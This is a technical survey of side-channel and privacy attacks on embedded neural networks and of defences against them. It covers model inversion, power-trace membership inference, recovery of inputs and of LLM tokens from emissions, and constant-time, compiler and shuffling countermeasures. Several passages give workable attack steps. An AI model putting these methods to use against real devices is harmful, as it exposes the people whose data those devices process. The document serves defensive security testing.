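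A guess of this kind may reflect only a general pattern, such as the link between smoking and a disease, which would expose people outside the training data just as much. Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on decision trees trained on surveys that included questions about infidelity and pornography. Their best attack used the number of training records on each path through the tree. It produced no false positives among people known to be in the training data, but its precision was much worse for everyone else, so taking part in the survey added to a person's risk.

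### Inversion from labels alone

Returning only labels does not prevent inversion. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) estimates the missing confidence scores from an input's distance to the decision boundary, then trains a network to turn scores back into records. Rough estimates are often good enough, because similar sets of scores produce similar reconstructions.

Kahla and Chen (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, use labels to find the centre of a class. The attacker starts with an image that the model already assigns to the target person and tests many points on a sphere around it. Points that get a different label show where the boundary is close, so the attacker moves the image away from them. On face recognition, the attack did better than the score-based attack they compared it with, and about as well as one with full access to the model.

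*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) trains substitute models on the target model's labels, then inverts the substitutes. It reports outperforming the previous best label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark it used. An attacker who can collect enough labels can therefore invert a model without its scores, although scores make inversion easier.

Research continued with papers such as *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). The older search has become a standard test. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, the documentation of a security-testing tool, describes a ready-made version of it and another version that needs far fewer queries because it estimates the best direction from random samples. A manufacturer can run such a test on its own model before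 deciding how much effort to put into hiding the scores.

### Inversion with scores from a chip

In all these attacks, the attacker either obtained scores or labels through an interface or had the model itself. No one appears to have published an inversion attack on class scores recovered from a chip's emissions, although nothing in the method rules it out.

The main obstacle is the number of queries. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. The face images had 10,304 pixels, and each step took about two queries per pixel. For the networks with hidden layers, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days at 70 milliseconds per query.

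Coqueret and Sentieys needed five traces to recover one set of logits, so a single step of the search would take about 103,000 traces, or nearly three hours at ten traces per second. The search needed five or six steps on average for the softmax regression model, which would take about 16 hours, and about 3,100 steps for a network with one hidden layer, which would take a year. These estimates assume that the attacker could read 40 scores as easily as ten. They also ignore that rounding logits to 8 bits would hide the effect of small changes to a pixel. Sampling random directions would reduce the number of queries.

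An attacker may find it easier to copy the model first, because a copy lets them calculate gradients exactly without further measurements. When Fredrikson and colleagues had the weights, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds for softmax regression and 21 minutes for the slowest network. Model theft can therefore threaten privacy even if the manufacturer does not mind losing the model.

Rounding the scores at the interface does not defend against either route, because the scores read inside the chip are much finer than the rounded ones. Even an 8-bit softmax output has steps of only about 0.004. In the 2015 experiments, rounding to the nearest 0.05 left no recognisable face and rounding to the nearest 0.1 left no image at all, but the experiments did not include an attacker who adapts to the rounding.

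### Membership inference from power traces

Sanjaya and Mishra demonstrated membership inference on real microcontrollers in a study published in October 2026. As far as they know, it is the first such attack on an embedded model to rely only on measured power traces. The attacker needs neither scores nor the predicted label.

The attacker does need several other things. They must have the candidate record, know its true class, submit it to the device and measure the power consumption. They also know the model's architecture, own a second device of the same type, and have other data from the same source as the training data. The attack works like this:

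1. The attacker splits their own data into four parts and trains a model on half of each. These shadow models imitate the target, but the attacker knows which records trained them.
2. The attacker runs each shadow model on the second device and records the power use for 2,000 members (records from its training data) and 2,000 non-members.
3. For each instant in the traces, the attacker measures how far apart the readings for members and non-members lie. The attacker keeps only the part of the trace around the largest differences.
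4. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces each trace to 50 numbers. For every class, the attacker trains a separate classifier to tell members from non-members.
5. The attacker runs the candidate record on the target device, processes the trace in the same way and reads the classifier's answer.

For step 3, the researchers used symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the readings for both groups are normally distributed with the same variance, it equals the squared difference between their averages divided by twice that variance. The differences were largest near argmax, so the researchers kept only the end of each trace, about 190 microseconds on an STM32F3 (with a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M4 processor) and 95 microseconds on an XMEGA (an 8-bit microcontroller).

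They found the end of the computation by matching a pattern in the trace. Each trace averaged five runs, so profiling took 80,000 recordings, compared with the 1.9 million that Coqueret and Sentieys used to recover exact logits.

### How well the attack worked

The researchers tested a fully connected and a convolutional network on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. They trained each model on 2,000 images, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels in greyscale.

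They measured success mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For comparison, they ran one attack using the model's full probabilities and another using only its labels. The table shows the results for the fully connected networks on the STM32F3.

| Data set | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | AUC, power traces | AUC, full probabilities | AUC, labels only |
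|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 92.2% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The power traces were almost as useful as the full probabilities on three of the four data sets. The XMEGA gave similar results, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.89. For the convolutional networks, the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.78 across the two chips. The power attack beat the label-only attack in 11 of the 16 combinations of chip, network and data set.

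The AUC is a poor measure of whether an attacker could confidently identify a particular record as a member of the training data. A better measure is the share of members the attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-members, compared with the 1% that guessing would find.

| Data set | Power traces | Full probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
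| CIFAR-10 | 6.8% | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 19.7% | 39.3% | 17.3% |

By this measure, the power attack on the MNIST model was barely better than guessing. Even with the 19.7% result for CINIC-10, the share of flagged candidates that were in the training data depends on how many of all the candidates were. That share is about 95% if half of the candidates are members, but only about 17% if one in 100 is.

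### The strongest result comes from a model nobody would ship

The CINIC-10 network classified 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new ones, when guessing would get 10%. It had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training data and learned almost nothing else. Assuming that every correctly classified image was in the training set gives an AUC of 0.87 for this model, but this method requires each image's true label.

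To find out how much of the leak came from whether predictions were correct, Sanjaya and Mishra repeated the attack using only correctly classified images. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69 for CINIC-10 and from 0.80 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. The attack lost most of its advantage over guessing, but the traces still revealed more than whether a prediction was correct.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data for the MNIST network. With 200 training images, accuracy was 30 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones, and the AUC on the STM32F3 was 0.79. With 5,000 images, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.57, almost the same as for the attack with full probabilities. A manufacturer can get a first estimate of the risk without an oscilloscope by comparing the model's accuracy on training and new images and running an ordinary membership attack on its probabilities.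 If that attack fails, the power attack probably won't do much better.

### What the traces revealed about the scores

Sanjaya and Mishra also tried to recover specific properties of the prediction from the traces. They used the CINIC-10 network on the STM32F3:

| Property | Correct | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, out of 10 | 62.2% | 11.1% |
| Whether the prediction was right | 61.6% | 56.5% |
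| Highest probability, in 8 ranges | 27.5% | 19.4% |
| Margin over the runner-up, in 9 ranges | 22.0% | 19.7% |

The traces revealed the predicted class fairly often, but little about the confidence or the margin. Each range was 0.1 wide, so even a correct answer gave only a rough score. The membership attack seems to combine many weak hints and does not need to recover the scores first. A device can therefore leak membership even if a tester fails to recover a single logit.

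The leak comes from other layers as well as argmax. A trace of argmax alone gave an AUC of 0.87 for the CINIC-10 network. Adding the last layer lowered it to 0.81, and adding the last hidden ReLU as well raised it to 0.91. A longer trace cannot contain less information, so the drop to 0.81 shows how much the result depends on how the attacker processes the trace.

When the researchers removed argmax from the traces, the AUC for the fully connected network stayed at 0.91. For the convolutional networks, it fell from 0.75 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 0.69 on CINIC-10. Protecting only argmax would therefore leave most of this leak in place.

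The attack also tolerated noise. Adding random noise as large as the variation in the trace itself lowered the AUC for the CINIC-10 network only to about 0.85. An attack trained on CIFAR-10 still reached 0.86 on CINIC-10, so the attacker's data need not match the target's exactly, but attacks transferred between dissimilar datasets often performed close to chance. The study does not report how much accuracy an attacker loses when moving to another board of the same type.

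On phones, an attacker may not need a probe to measure energy use. Sanjaya and Mishra cite another 2026 attack in which an ordinary app did this through standard Android interfaces. The attack targeted models that save energy by stopping early or skipping parts of the network. The attacker had to add crafted records to the training data, so the threat applies only to models trained on data from outsiders.

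### Reading the category of an input

Someone near a device may only want to know what it has just detected. If the device does not show its prediction, the category of the input can be secret. On an ordinary CPU, running time can be enough to distinguish most classes. *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced this leak in PyTorch mainly to max pooling, whose running time depended on the data.

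Researchers used FINN, an open-source tool, to convert a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 into an FPGA circuit, and recorded the circuit's electromagnetic emissions for 10,000 images. A second neural network, trained on 90% of the traces, identified the correct one of the ten classes for 43.8% of the remaining traces.

The design of the circuit made a difference. FINN can fold a layer, which means that it splits the calculation into smaller parts and processes them over more clock cycles. This saves hardware but takes longer:

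| Folding | Category recovered | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

The highest level of folding roughly halved the attack's success but made the device 13 times slower than the lowest. Success was still well above the 10% expected from guessing, and an attacker with more than 9,000 profiling traces might do better. The researchers also had to move the probe for the highly folded design because its emissions appeared in a different place, and a tester who didn't move it could have concluded that the design did not leak.

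Building both the arithmetic and memory from the FPGA's general-purpose logic instead of its specialised blocks reduced the success rate to 34.6%, compared with 38% to 40% for the other combinations. Each figure is based on only 1,000 test images and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so this small advantage is uncertain.

An attack trained on one of these circuits usually did no better than guessing on another, even though both ran the same network. This does little to protect a manufacturer whose units all contain the same circuit, because an attacker can buy one and train the attack on it.

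### Recovering the input itself

*I Know What You See* (2018) describes an attack that recovered images from the power consumption of a neural-network accelerator, targeting the circuit that carries out convolutions. The attacker first learned how power use depended on the data, then reconstructed images from power traces recorded while the device was working.

In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images that several different models had processed on a commercial product, Google's Coral Edge TPU. They combined a profiled attack on the device's electromagnetic emissions with a generative neural network. The timing attack by Nakai and colleagues had failed on the same accelerator, so a device that resists one side-channel attack may still be vulnerable to another.

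As in model inversion, a generative network can invent plausible details, so a sharp picture alone is weak evidence that such an attack has worked. A tester should check whether the attack recovers features that differ between similar inputs, such as the identity of a face or the position of a tumour.

These attacks expose the people whose data the device is processing now, whether or not they were in the training data. They also bypass every protection applied to the scores. For a camera or medical sensor, the early layers may therefore need protection to preserve the user's privacy as well as to keep the weights secret.

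### Words from a language model

The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state, a list of numbers, by a large table of weights to produce a logit for every token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this layer in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, running on a Raspberry Pi 5.

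A probe under the circuit board recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". A neural network trained on these traces identified the word from new traces 97.2% of the time. With only 250 training traces per word, it was still right 89% of the time. The network worked on spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. Networks that received the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time, so a tester who tried only raw traces could have missed the leak.

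The researchers then estimated the hidden state from the trace. Because the model's weights are public, they could multiply this estimate by the table of weights to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 words used in profiling, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 other words, the best version of the attack ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five. This may be enough to reveal that a conversation is about medicine, but not to read the text.

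They also tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the same hidden state. They trained a second language model on 2.7 million pairs of prompts and hidden states generated in software. The reconstruction contained the secret word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. This is the closest published work to model inversion on values recovered from a chip, although it starts from the hidden state rather than the scores and recovers the current input rather than training data.

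However, every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of the profiled words and nothing else. The attack typically returned a paraphrase of that instruction. A real question to a medical assistant would be longer and much less predictable, and the experiment does not show that an attacker could recover one.

The measurement conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's clock speed, used a hardware signal to mark the start of the last layer, and made sure the secret word was always the second token of the reply. They suggest that an attacker could find the right part of the trace by matching patterns and profile the device over several sessions, but they did not test the attack that way.

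## Constant-time code for activations, softmax and argmax

Constant-time code closes many of the leaks described so far. Argmax and ReLU need only a few extra instructions, and a device that returns only labels can skip softmax. However, compilers can undo the protection, and constant-time code does not hide what a probe measures.

For cryptographic software, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Let's DOIT*, summarise the standard practice in three rules:

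1. Never branch on a condition that depends on secret data.
2. Never access memory at an address that depends on secret data.
3. Avoid arithmetic instructions on secret data if their running time depends on the values.

In a classifier, the secret data includes the logits, the probabilities and everything the code calculates from them. If the weights or inputs also need protection, the secret data also includes the values in the hidden layers. The number of classes and the size of each layer are usually not secret, so loop counts can depend on them.

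### Argmax without a branch

The usual argmax loop overwrites the best score only when it meets a higher one. A constant-time loop writes the score and the label every time, using either the new values or the old ones:

```
best = score[0];
label = 0;
for (i = 1; i < 10; i++) {
    mask = (best - score[i]) >> 31;
    best = (score[i] & mask) | (best & ~mask);
    label = (i & mask) | (label & ~mask);
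}
```

All the variables are signed 32-bit integers. If the new score is higher, the subtraction gives a negative number, whose top bit is 1. Shifting it right by 31 places copies that bit into every position, so the mask consists of 32 ones. Otherwise, it consists of 32 zeros. Each of the last two lines then keeps one value and clears the other. (This bit mask has nothing to do with masking, the defence that splits secret values into random shares.)

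The table shows one pass through the loop for scores of 12 and 31, in both orders:

| | 12, then 31 | 31, then 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score minus new score | −19 | 19 |
| Mask | 32 ones | 32 zeros |
| Best score afterwards | 31 | 31 |
| Label afterwards | 1 | 0 |

The processor executes the same instructions in both cases. If the scores are equal, the mask is zero and the earlier class stays in place, as in the ordinary loop.

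The subtraction cannot overflow with 8-bit scores, but 32-bit scores need a 64-bit subtraction and a shift of 63 places. In C, the result of shifting a negative number to the right depends on the compiler, so developers should confirm that theirs copies the sign bit.

### ReLU and the weights its timing reveals

ReLU only has to check the sign of a value. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, propose this version for an 8-bit value v:

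out = ~(v >> 7) & v

For −123, or 10000101, the shift gives 11111111. Inverting this gives 00000000, so the output is 0. For 123, the shift gives 00000000, the inverse is 11111111, and the output is 123.

Nakai and colleagues used ReLU's running time to create adversarial examples, while Maji and colleagues used it to recover weights. Maji's group tested an 8-bit ATmega328P, a 32-bit Cortex-M0+ and their own RISC-V chip. They assumed that the attacker could choose 8-bit inputs, time each operation separately and learn the number and size of the layers by other means.

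The attack is easiest to follow for a fixed-point network, which uses only integers. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 108 and one of its weights is −7. The attacker sets all the other inputs to zero and raises this one from 0 to 255. At 16, the sum is no longer positive and ReLU's running time changes. A weight of −8 would change it at 14, and a weight of −3 at 36. The weights have only four bits, so the attacker can look for a bias consistent with all the switching points, then work out each weight.

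Positive weights never make this sum negative, so the attacker first lowers the starting sum to −92 by taking an input with a known weight of −1 and setting it to 200. A weight of 4 then makes the sum cross zero when its input reaches 23. If several combinations of weights and bias fit the observations, the attacker collects more switching points.

An attacker can also learn about the weights of a floating-point network by timing each multiplication. None of the three chips had floating-point hardware, so they multiplied in software, which took different times for different mantissas (the significant digits of a number). On the ATmega328P, every 7-bit weight mantissa produced a unique pattern of times across the possible inputs, so the attacker could identify the mantissa by looking up its pattern in a table measured beforehand. The attacker could then use the ReLU switching points to work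 out the signs and exponents of the weights, up to a common factor that does not affect the label.

A binary network was the easiest target because its weights are all 1 or −1 and the code took longer when it negated an input, so timing revealed each weight. Maji and colleagues tested floating-point, fixed-point and binary versions of a two-layer MNIST network. They recovered every floating-point parameter to within 1% and the parameters of the other two versions exactly.

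They also recovered private inputs. On the ATmega328P, converting a pixel to floating point took longer for smaller exponents, and the multiplications revealed the mantissa. If the program instead divided each pixel by 255, simple power analysis was enough, because the division routine performed an extra subtraction for every 1 in the result, which left a double peak in the trace. Both methods recovered the test images exactly, including photographs. A third method, which detected skipped multiplications by zero, recovered handwritten digits reasonably well but would not work on general images.

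The floating-point method was difficult to use on the other two chips because the conversion took nearly the same time for every pixel. Division still leaked on the Cortex-M0+, which performs it in software, but not on the RISC-V chip, which has a hardware divider that always takes 32 cycles.

### What the countermeasures cost

To protect the multiplications, Maji and colleagues gave all the weights in a layer the same exponent, which replaced floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. They also suggest building the division by 255 into the first layer's parameters, so that the device never has to carry it out. The table shows the cycles for 25 multiplications and additions:

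| Chip | Original floating point | Constant-time version |
|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V | 7,530 | 209 |

The weights also used a quarter less memory. The large savings on the 32-bit chips come from dropping software floating point, so a model that already uses 8-bit integers would not get them. The constant-time ReLU was slower than the ordinary one for fixed-point numbers, but faster for floating-point numbers because it avoided a slow comparison.

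### Sigmoid and tanh with a fixed number of steps

Library versions of sigmoid and tanh often take different paths for different inputs. A constant-time version can use an approximation with a fixed number of operations. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, use this formula for tanh:

tanh(x) ≈ x × (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

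At x = 1, the formula gives 0.761594, which is correct to six decimal places. It becomes less accurate further from zero, so the code returns 1 above 4.97 and −1 below −4.97, the points where the formula's error equals the error from returning 1 or −1. The code always evaluates the formula, then uses a bit mask to choose between the result and the fixed value.

Sigmoid needs no separate approximation, because sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½ × tanh(x/2). The researchers built GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, from the same formula.

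They measured all five functions on an STM32F411 with a Cortex-M4 processor running at 84 MHz, using 32-bit floating-point numbers:

| Function | Ordinary version, average cycles | Constant-time version, cycles | Largest error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.0011 |

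Every run of the constant-time functions took exactly 108 cycles, while the ordinary GELU took up to 503. An earlier set with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh took 88 cycles per function.

The error figures for GELU and Swish are slightly too low because the researchers tested only whole numbers, from −500 to 500. Above 8, their Swish returns x. This causes the error of 0.0011 at 9 shown in the table, but just above 8 the error is about 0.0027. Even this larger error is small compared with the rounding error in most 8-bit models.

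The researchers added dummy arithmetic to ReLU so that it would take as long as the other functions, which hides which function the network uses. This made ReLU 12 times slower and would add about 12 milliseconds per prediction in a network with 10,000 ReLU neurons. A manufacturer that does not need to hide the choice of function can leave out the dummy arithmetic, since the ordinary ReLU on this chip contained no branch and already took the same time for every input.

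Tyvodar and colleagues tested individual functions, not complete networks, and did not cover softmax or argmax. However, a two-class classifier often uses sigmoid for its final score and could use their version directly.

### Leaving out softmax, or making it constant-time

If a product needs only the label, the simplest protection is to remove softmax and apply argmax to the logits. The label stays the same, or may be more accurate than one based on 8-bit probabilities, because rounding can create a tie between two classes whose logits differ. Removing softmax also removes its search for the highest logit, its exponentials and any rule for skipping classes, but argmax still has to be constant-time.

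A product that needs probabilities can use the following steps:

1. Find the highest logit with the branch-free comparison used for argmax.
2. Subtract it from every logit.
3. Calculate an exponential for every class, including those too far below the maximum to matter. Set unwanted results to zero with a bit mask.
4. Add up the exponentials and divide each one by the total, using a division whose running time is fixed.

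For floating-point numbers, the exponential can be a short polynomial. The code first writes x as k × ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between about −0.35 and 0.35. Then

exp(x) = 2ᵏ × exp(r) ≈ 2ᵏ × (1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + r⁴/24)

For x = −2, k is −3 and r is 0.0794. The polynomial gives 1.0827, and dividing by 8 gives 0.1353, which is correct to four decimal places. The error never exceeds about 0.006% of the result, whereas an 8-bit probability has steps of 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2ᵏ only changes the exponent of the floating-point number, so it needs no loop. The code should also use a bit mask to limit very negative inputs, which could otherwise produce subnormal numbers.

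An 8-bit model can look up the exponentials for softmax in a table. The difference between a logit and the maximum has only 256 possible values, so the table can hold the exponential of each one, and the only loss of accuracy comes from rounding the entries. To make the memory access pattern independent of the logits, the code has to read all 256 entries for every class and keep the right one with a bit mask. With ten classes, that means 2,560 reads instead of ten.

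In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) tried reading only part of each table in an encryption program. A cache loads memory in blocks called lines, so they read one entry from each line instead of every entry. In their simplest timing model, this still increased the decryption time from about 200,000 cycles to 1.08 million. The position read within each line also depends on the secret, so the method does not fully satisfy the second rule.

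On a microcontroller without a data cache, a single table lookup may take the same time at every address. Developers should measure this before relying on it, because the delay in reading from flash memory can vary.

### How compilers undo the protection

A compiler has to preserve a program's results but not its running time. If it detects that a bit mask selects between two values, it may replace the mask with a branch.

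Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for this problem in eight cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. The compiler had introduced a secret-dependent branch in 7.5% of the 5,716 compiled programs and a secret-dependent memory access in 6.4%. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including one whose source code had been formally verified.

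One of the failures involved the same selection pattern as the argmax code above. LLVM replaced the pattern with a general "select" operation, which it then translated differently for each processor. On RISC-V, it produced branches. On 32-bit Arm, when optimising for size, some versions calculated the address of the chosen value and loaded the value from there, which breaks the second rule. In argmax, either change could expose the pattern of updates again.

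Compilers also skipped calculations. In one case, LLVM used a branch to avoid a single XOR that would have had no effect. In their own experiment, the researchers got LLVM to skip a division. The same could happen to softmax code that clears the results for low-scoring classes, if the compiler calculates those exponentials only when they are used.

Turning optimisation off is not a reliable solution. Schneider and colleagues still found problems without it, though fewer. Tyvodar and colleagues consider debug builds unsuitable, and checked that their masked functions kept the intended form at three optimisation levels. They warn that link-time optimisation, which rewrites the program as a whole, may still introduce branches. The ordinary "x if positive, otherwise 0" expression compiled safely for ReLU, but their similar code for choosing the fixed values for sigmoid and tanh did not run in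 constant time.

In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) examine which optimisations cause these problems and how developers can disable them without modifying the compiler. Ganz and colleagues instead modified CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. The developer marks the secret variables, an analysis tool finds everything that depends on them, and the compiler replaces the affected branches with code that always executes both sides. They tested this approach on a door opener that uses encryption, so its overhead for a neural network is unknown.

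### Instructions that take variable time

Even a program without branches can take longer for some values if individual instructions do. On the RISC-V processor used by Ganz and colleagues, multiplication and division could finish early for certain operands. Their static analysis of the branch-free decryption code allowed two to seven cycles per multiplication and gave a total of between 63,800 and 69,600 cycles. The compiler had used a multiplication to calculate a remainder at a point where the source code contained none.

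The argmax code above uses only subtraction, shifts and bitwise operations, which normally take a fixed time. The final division in softmax is a greater risk, especially on chips that divide in software. Maji and colleagues found that division on the Cortex-M0+ took longer when the result contained more 1s. The multiplications in the last layer also need checking. The Cortex-M0+ and RISC-V chips in *Leaky Nets* multiply integers in a single cycle, but other processors with the same instruction set may not. Developers should look up the timing of each instruction for the exact processor in the product.

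### Checking the compiled program

The first check is to read the machine code for argmax, softmax and the activation functions, as in the earlier checklist. Automated tools can then compare runs of the program with different secret values. Developers should repeat both checks whenever they change the compiler, its settings or the surrounding code. In one test by Schneider and colleagues, moving the selection code into its own function was enough for a compiler to reintroduce the leak.

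Schneider and colleagues run the compiled program in an emulator with different secrets and compare the instructions it executes and the memory addresses it uses. Any difference between runs shows that the secret affects the instructions or the addresses. Because the tool tries only a limited number of secrets, it can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none.

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler comparison. Its tool sorts the executed instructions into 13 categories and compares the totals for different inputs. It ignores their order, so it would not distinguish two runs of an ordinary argmax loop that update the maximum the same number of times but at different positions. Tests should therefore include inputs that cause different numbers of updates, such as scores in rising order and scores in falling order.

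Neither method detects an instruction that takes longer for some values, so the tester also needs to count cycles on the chip itself. Tyvodar and colleagues used the Cortex-M4's built-in cycle counter. They disabled interrupts, ran each function once before measuring and then timed every input five times. Each of their constant-time functions took the same number of cycles for every input.

If the counts vary, the tester must check whether the variation depends on the secret. Ganz and colleagues compared the times for one fixed input with those for random inputs using Welch's t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the noise. By convention, a value above 4.5 indicates a leak. Removing the branches reduced the standard deviation of the decryption time from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles, but some tests still exceeded 4.5, probably because of the cache. After the researchers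 changed the table lookups, no test exceeded 4.5, although the running time still varied slightly.

### Equal time does not mean equal power

Maji and colleagues attacked their own constant-time code on the ATmega328P. They correlated its power use with the Hamming weight of each product and recovered the sign and size of a model weight. Using a t-test, they also distinguished positive from negative inputs to the constant-time ReLU after little more than 25 measurements.

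The bit mask probably causes the ReLU leak, and it also let Coqueret and colleagues read neuron states with a probe. The constant-time argmax has the same weakness because its mask contains 32 ones whenever the maximum changes and 32 zeros otherwise. A probe may therefore reveal the same updates that a branch would have revealed through timing. The loop also still loads every logit, and Coqueret and Sentieys recovered all ten scores from that step.

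## Shuffling and random delays

When the processor handles the classes in a fixed order, an attacker with a probe can learn which class each score belongs to as well as its value. Shuffling randomises the order on each run, so a reading of 54 could belong to any class. Random delays vary the timing of operations, so an attacker cannot easily align one trace with the next. Both defences can add little overhead, but the secret values remain in the trace.

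### What a random order hides

Ten classes have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, which is 21.8 bits of uncertainty. A simpler variant picks a random starting class and continues in the usual sequence, for example 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. This variant has only ten possible orders, or 3.3 bits.

The number of possible orders is a poor guide to how many traces an attack needs. Suppose an attacker uses a correlation attack to recover one weight in the last layer, on a device that shuffles its ten output neurons. At any fixed instant, the targeted operation happens in only one run out of ten. In the other nine, the reading comes from another class and is unrelated to the attacker's prediction, so the correlation falls to about a tenth of its value without shuffling. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises about 100-fold.

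The attacker can do better by adding up the readings from all ten positions in each trace. The sum always includes the right operation, but also the variation from nine others. Its variance is about ten times that of one reading, so the correlation falls by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and the attack needs about ten times as many traces. For an attack that takes 1,000 traces without shuffling, the figures might be:

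| Attack | Correlation | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| Random order, one position | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Random order, all ten positions added | 0.095 | 10,000 |

*Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012) gives both reductions in correlation and cites Mangard's formulas for converting them into numbers of traces. It credits the adding attack to *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures* (2000). In that paper, Clavier, Coron and Dabbous wrote that such defences increase an attacker's work but do not generally make attacks infeasible. This research concerned encryption keys, but the arithmetic applies to any secret that stays fixed from run to run.

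Even the tenfold increase is not guaranteed. In simulations with 16 shuffled operations and little noise, Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that a profiled attack needed fewer traces if it weighted the possible positions by probability instead of adding the readings. They describe shuffling as a way to amplify existing noise. It therefore protects least on the simple, low-noise chips that many edge devices use.

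### Writing a correct shuffle

The Fisher–Yates algorithm, which Wu and colleagues proposed for argmax, produces every order with equal probability if the random numbers are good:

```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    order[i] = i;
for (i = 9; i > 0; i--) {
    j = random_below(i + 1);
    temp = order[i];
    order[i] = order[j];
    order[j] = temp;
}
```

Here random_below(i + 1) returns a whole number from 0 to i. The first pass chooses one of ten classes for the last place, the next chooses one of the remaining nine for the place before it, and so on. These choices can be made in 10 × 9 × … × 2 ways, each giving a different order.

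A common mistake is to choose j from all the places on every pass. With three classes and three passes, this gives 27 equally likely series of choices but only six possible orders. Three of the orders each result from five of the 27 series, and the other three each result from four.

The random numbers can also be biased. If random_below(10) takes a 4-bit random number and returns the remainder after division by 10, the values 0 to 5 come up twice as often as 6 to 9. The code should discard any number above 9 and draw again. The repeated draws make the running time vary, but an attacker can't infer the accepted number from that variation.

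A slightly uneven shuffle matters less than a leak about the order. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues deliberately chose j from all the places because it was faster, and shuffled 16 entries in 362 cycles on an 8-bit microcontroller. They measured how far the resulting orders were from a uniform distribution, and for nine entries the distance was 0.0006. If the order was perfectly uniform but an attacker knew only the Hamming weight of its first entry, the distance was 0.0023, almost four times as large.

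A predictable random number generator is far more serious. In C, the rand() function uses the same seed every time the program starts, unless the developer sets another one. An attacker who restarts the device before each measurement would get the same order every time and could proceed as if there were no shuffling. Developers should use the chip's hardware generator, or at least seed a secure generator from it.

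Shuffling argmax can also reveal ties between classes. If two classes tie for the highest 8-bit score, the ordinary loop returns whichever it meets first. Shuffling changes that order, so the label may change when the attacker repeats the input, which reveals the tie even to an attacker who sees only labels. Breaking ties by class number prevents this.

The shuffle must also cover every step that handles a score. If the last layer still calculates and stores its outputs in class order, an attacker can ignore the shuffled argmax and study the earlier part of the trace.

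### How the order leaks

Before loading a score, the processor reads a class number from the order array. This read can leak in the same way as the score. An attacker who recovers the order can rearrange the readings from each trace to undo the shuffling.

In *BlackJack*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) found an even larger leak in the shuffle itself. To choose the index j, software often draws a large random number and takes the remainder after dividing it by i + 1. They tested a Cortex-M0+, whose software division Maji and colleagues had found to leak. The attacker knows the divisor, because it decreases by one on each pass, and only has to work out the random number. Using classifiers trained on earlier measurements, they did this with 100% accuracy from a single trace. They concluded that software shuffling of this kind provided no additional security.

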